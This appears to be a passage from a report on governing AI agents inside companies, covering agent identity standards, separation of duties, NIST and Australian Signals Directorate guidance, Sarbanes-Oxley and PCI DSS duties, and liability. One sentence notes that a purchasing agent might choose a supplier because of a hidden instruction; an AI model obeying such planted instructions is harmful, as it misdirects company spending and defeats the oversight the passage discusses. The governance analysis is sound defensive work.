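The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organizations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, since agents face many of the same threats as other IT systems. But they say that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

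NIST emphasizes continuity more. Its post describes shared credentials, permanent keys, overly broad access and careless approvals as problems that identity specialists have fought for decades, and calls existing standards the foundation for new ones. Flanagan (2026) had a similar impression of the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan writes that much of the discussion about agents wasn't new, but that agents bring back old unsolved problems at greater speed and scale.

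Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that a company can't get suitable identity systems for agents by extending those it has for people. An agent can be copied any number of times, can respond to the same input with different actions, and may remember nothing between sessions. It also has no legal standing, so a person or organization has to answer for it. They identify five gaps, including the lack of any way to verify an agent's intent or trace responsibility through a long chain of agents, and say that more engineering alone won't close them. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. The submission promotes Aegis Labs' own specification.

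Otsuka and colleagues write that identity systems built for people "have collapsed" under the weight of agents, and cite the organizations that still use shared keys. Some of their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An organization that never gave its agents separate accounts isn't evidence that separate accounts don't work. They also say that one family of standards for identifying running software is ready for production, and report that the payments company Block already uses it with OAuth, the standard for delegating access.

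The two sides are also partly addressing different situations. NIST's planned project covers agents inside an organization and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Otsuka and colleagues are more worried about agents that cross organizational boundaries. They find no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace authority back to a person when one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which passes it to a third. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation similarly found existing standards workable for agents within one organization but inadequate once agents act across several.

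The decision to create an agent mostly falls on the easier side of that line because the clerk, the approver, the register and the finance system all belong to one company, which can require separate accounts and independent approval today. The problem of intent remains, since no identity check can show whether the purchasing agent chose a supplier for its price or because of a hidden instruction. The company therefore has reason to limit what the agent can spend, but it doesn't need to wait for a new identity system before dividing the duties.

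### What is binding and what is advice

No major law seems to explicitly require that someone other than the builder approve a new AI agent. Older, more general duties can still require a company to control what its agents do.

For companies listed in the United States, the most important law is probably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. The act doesn't mention agents or prescribe a division of duties, and it has no bearing on the canteen agent. But if an agent places orders or releases payments that end up in the accounts, management may have to show that the controls over it work. Ana's ability to create a supplier and have her agent pay it could count as a deficiency, and as a "material weakness" if it creates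 a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts that nobody would catch in time.

US federal agencies must follow the GAO's internal control standards and apply SP 800-53 to most of their systems, while private companies can treat both as advice unless a contract or regulator says otherwise. Contracts require businesses that handle payment cards to meet the industry's security standard, PCI DSS. That standard requires periodic reviews of access by application and system accounts, which would include an agent's own account if the agent can reach card data.

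Responsibility after an accident is less clear. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and noted that the European Union's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. Kotz summarizes comments to NIST from two industry coalitions that want organizations to keep records distinguishing what a person intended from what an agent did. Such records would help however the law develops, and auditors need them anyway.

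The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is advisory, and the agencies state that it isn't legal advice. Few companies are likely to follow all of it. The agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the clerk's purchasing agent no matter how many people approved it. A company that lets an agent spend money should at least record who decided to depart from that advice and why.

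NIST's agent-identity project is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the project's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In October, NIST published a post on design tenets for agent identity systems. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The center plans to produce a practice guide based on commercially available products. The concept paper has many questions about how to identify agents, limit their access and log their actions, but none about who in an organization may create or approve an agent. The guide may therefore leave out the division of duties unless the comments have changed its scope.

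The SP 800-53 overlays would be more directly useful because that catalog contains AC-5, but progress on them has been slow. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026, but the outline concerns predictive AI, such as software that forecasts demand. As of October 20, 2026, when the project became COSIS, its page listed no draft for single agents or groups of agents. Under the executive order behind the new name, federal agencies must also write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so searches for the drafts should include "SI agents" as well as "AI agents". Until the drafts appear, a company can base its policy on AC-5 as it stands and separate the duties of building an agent, granting its access and approving it.
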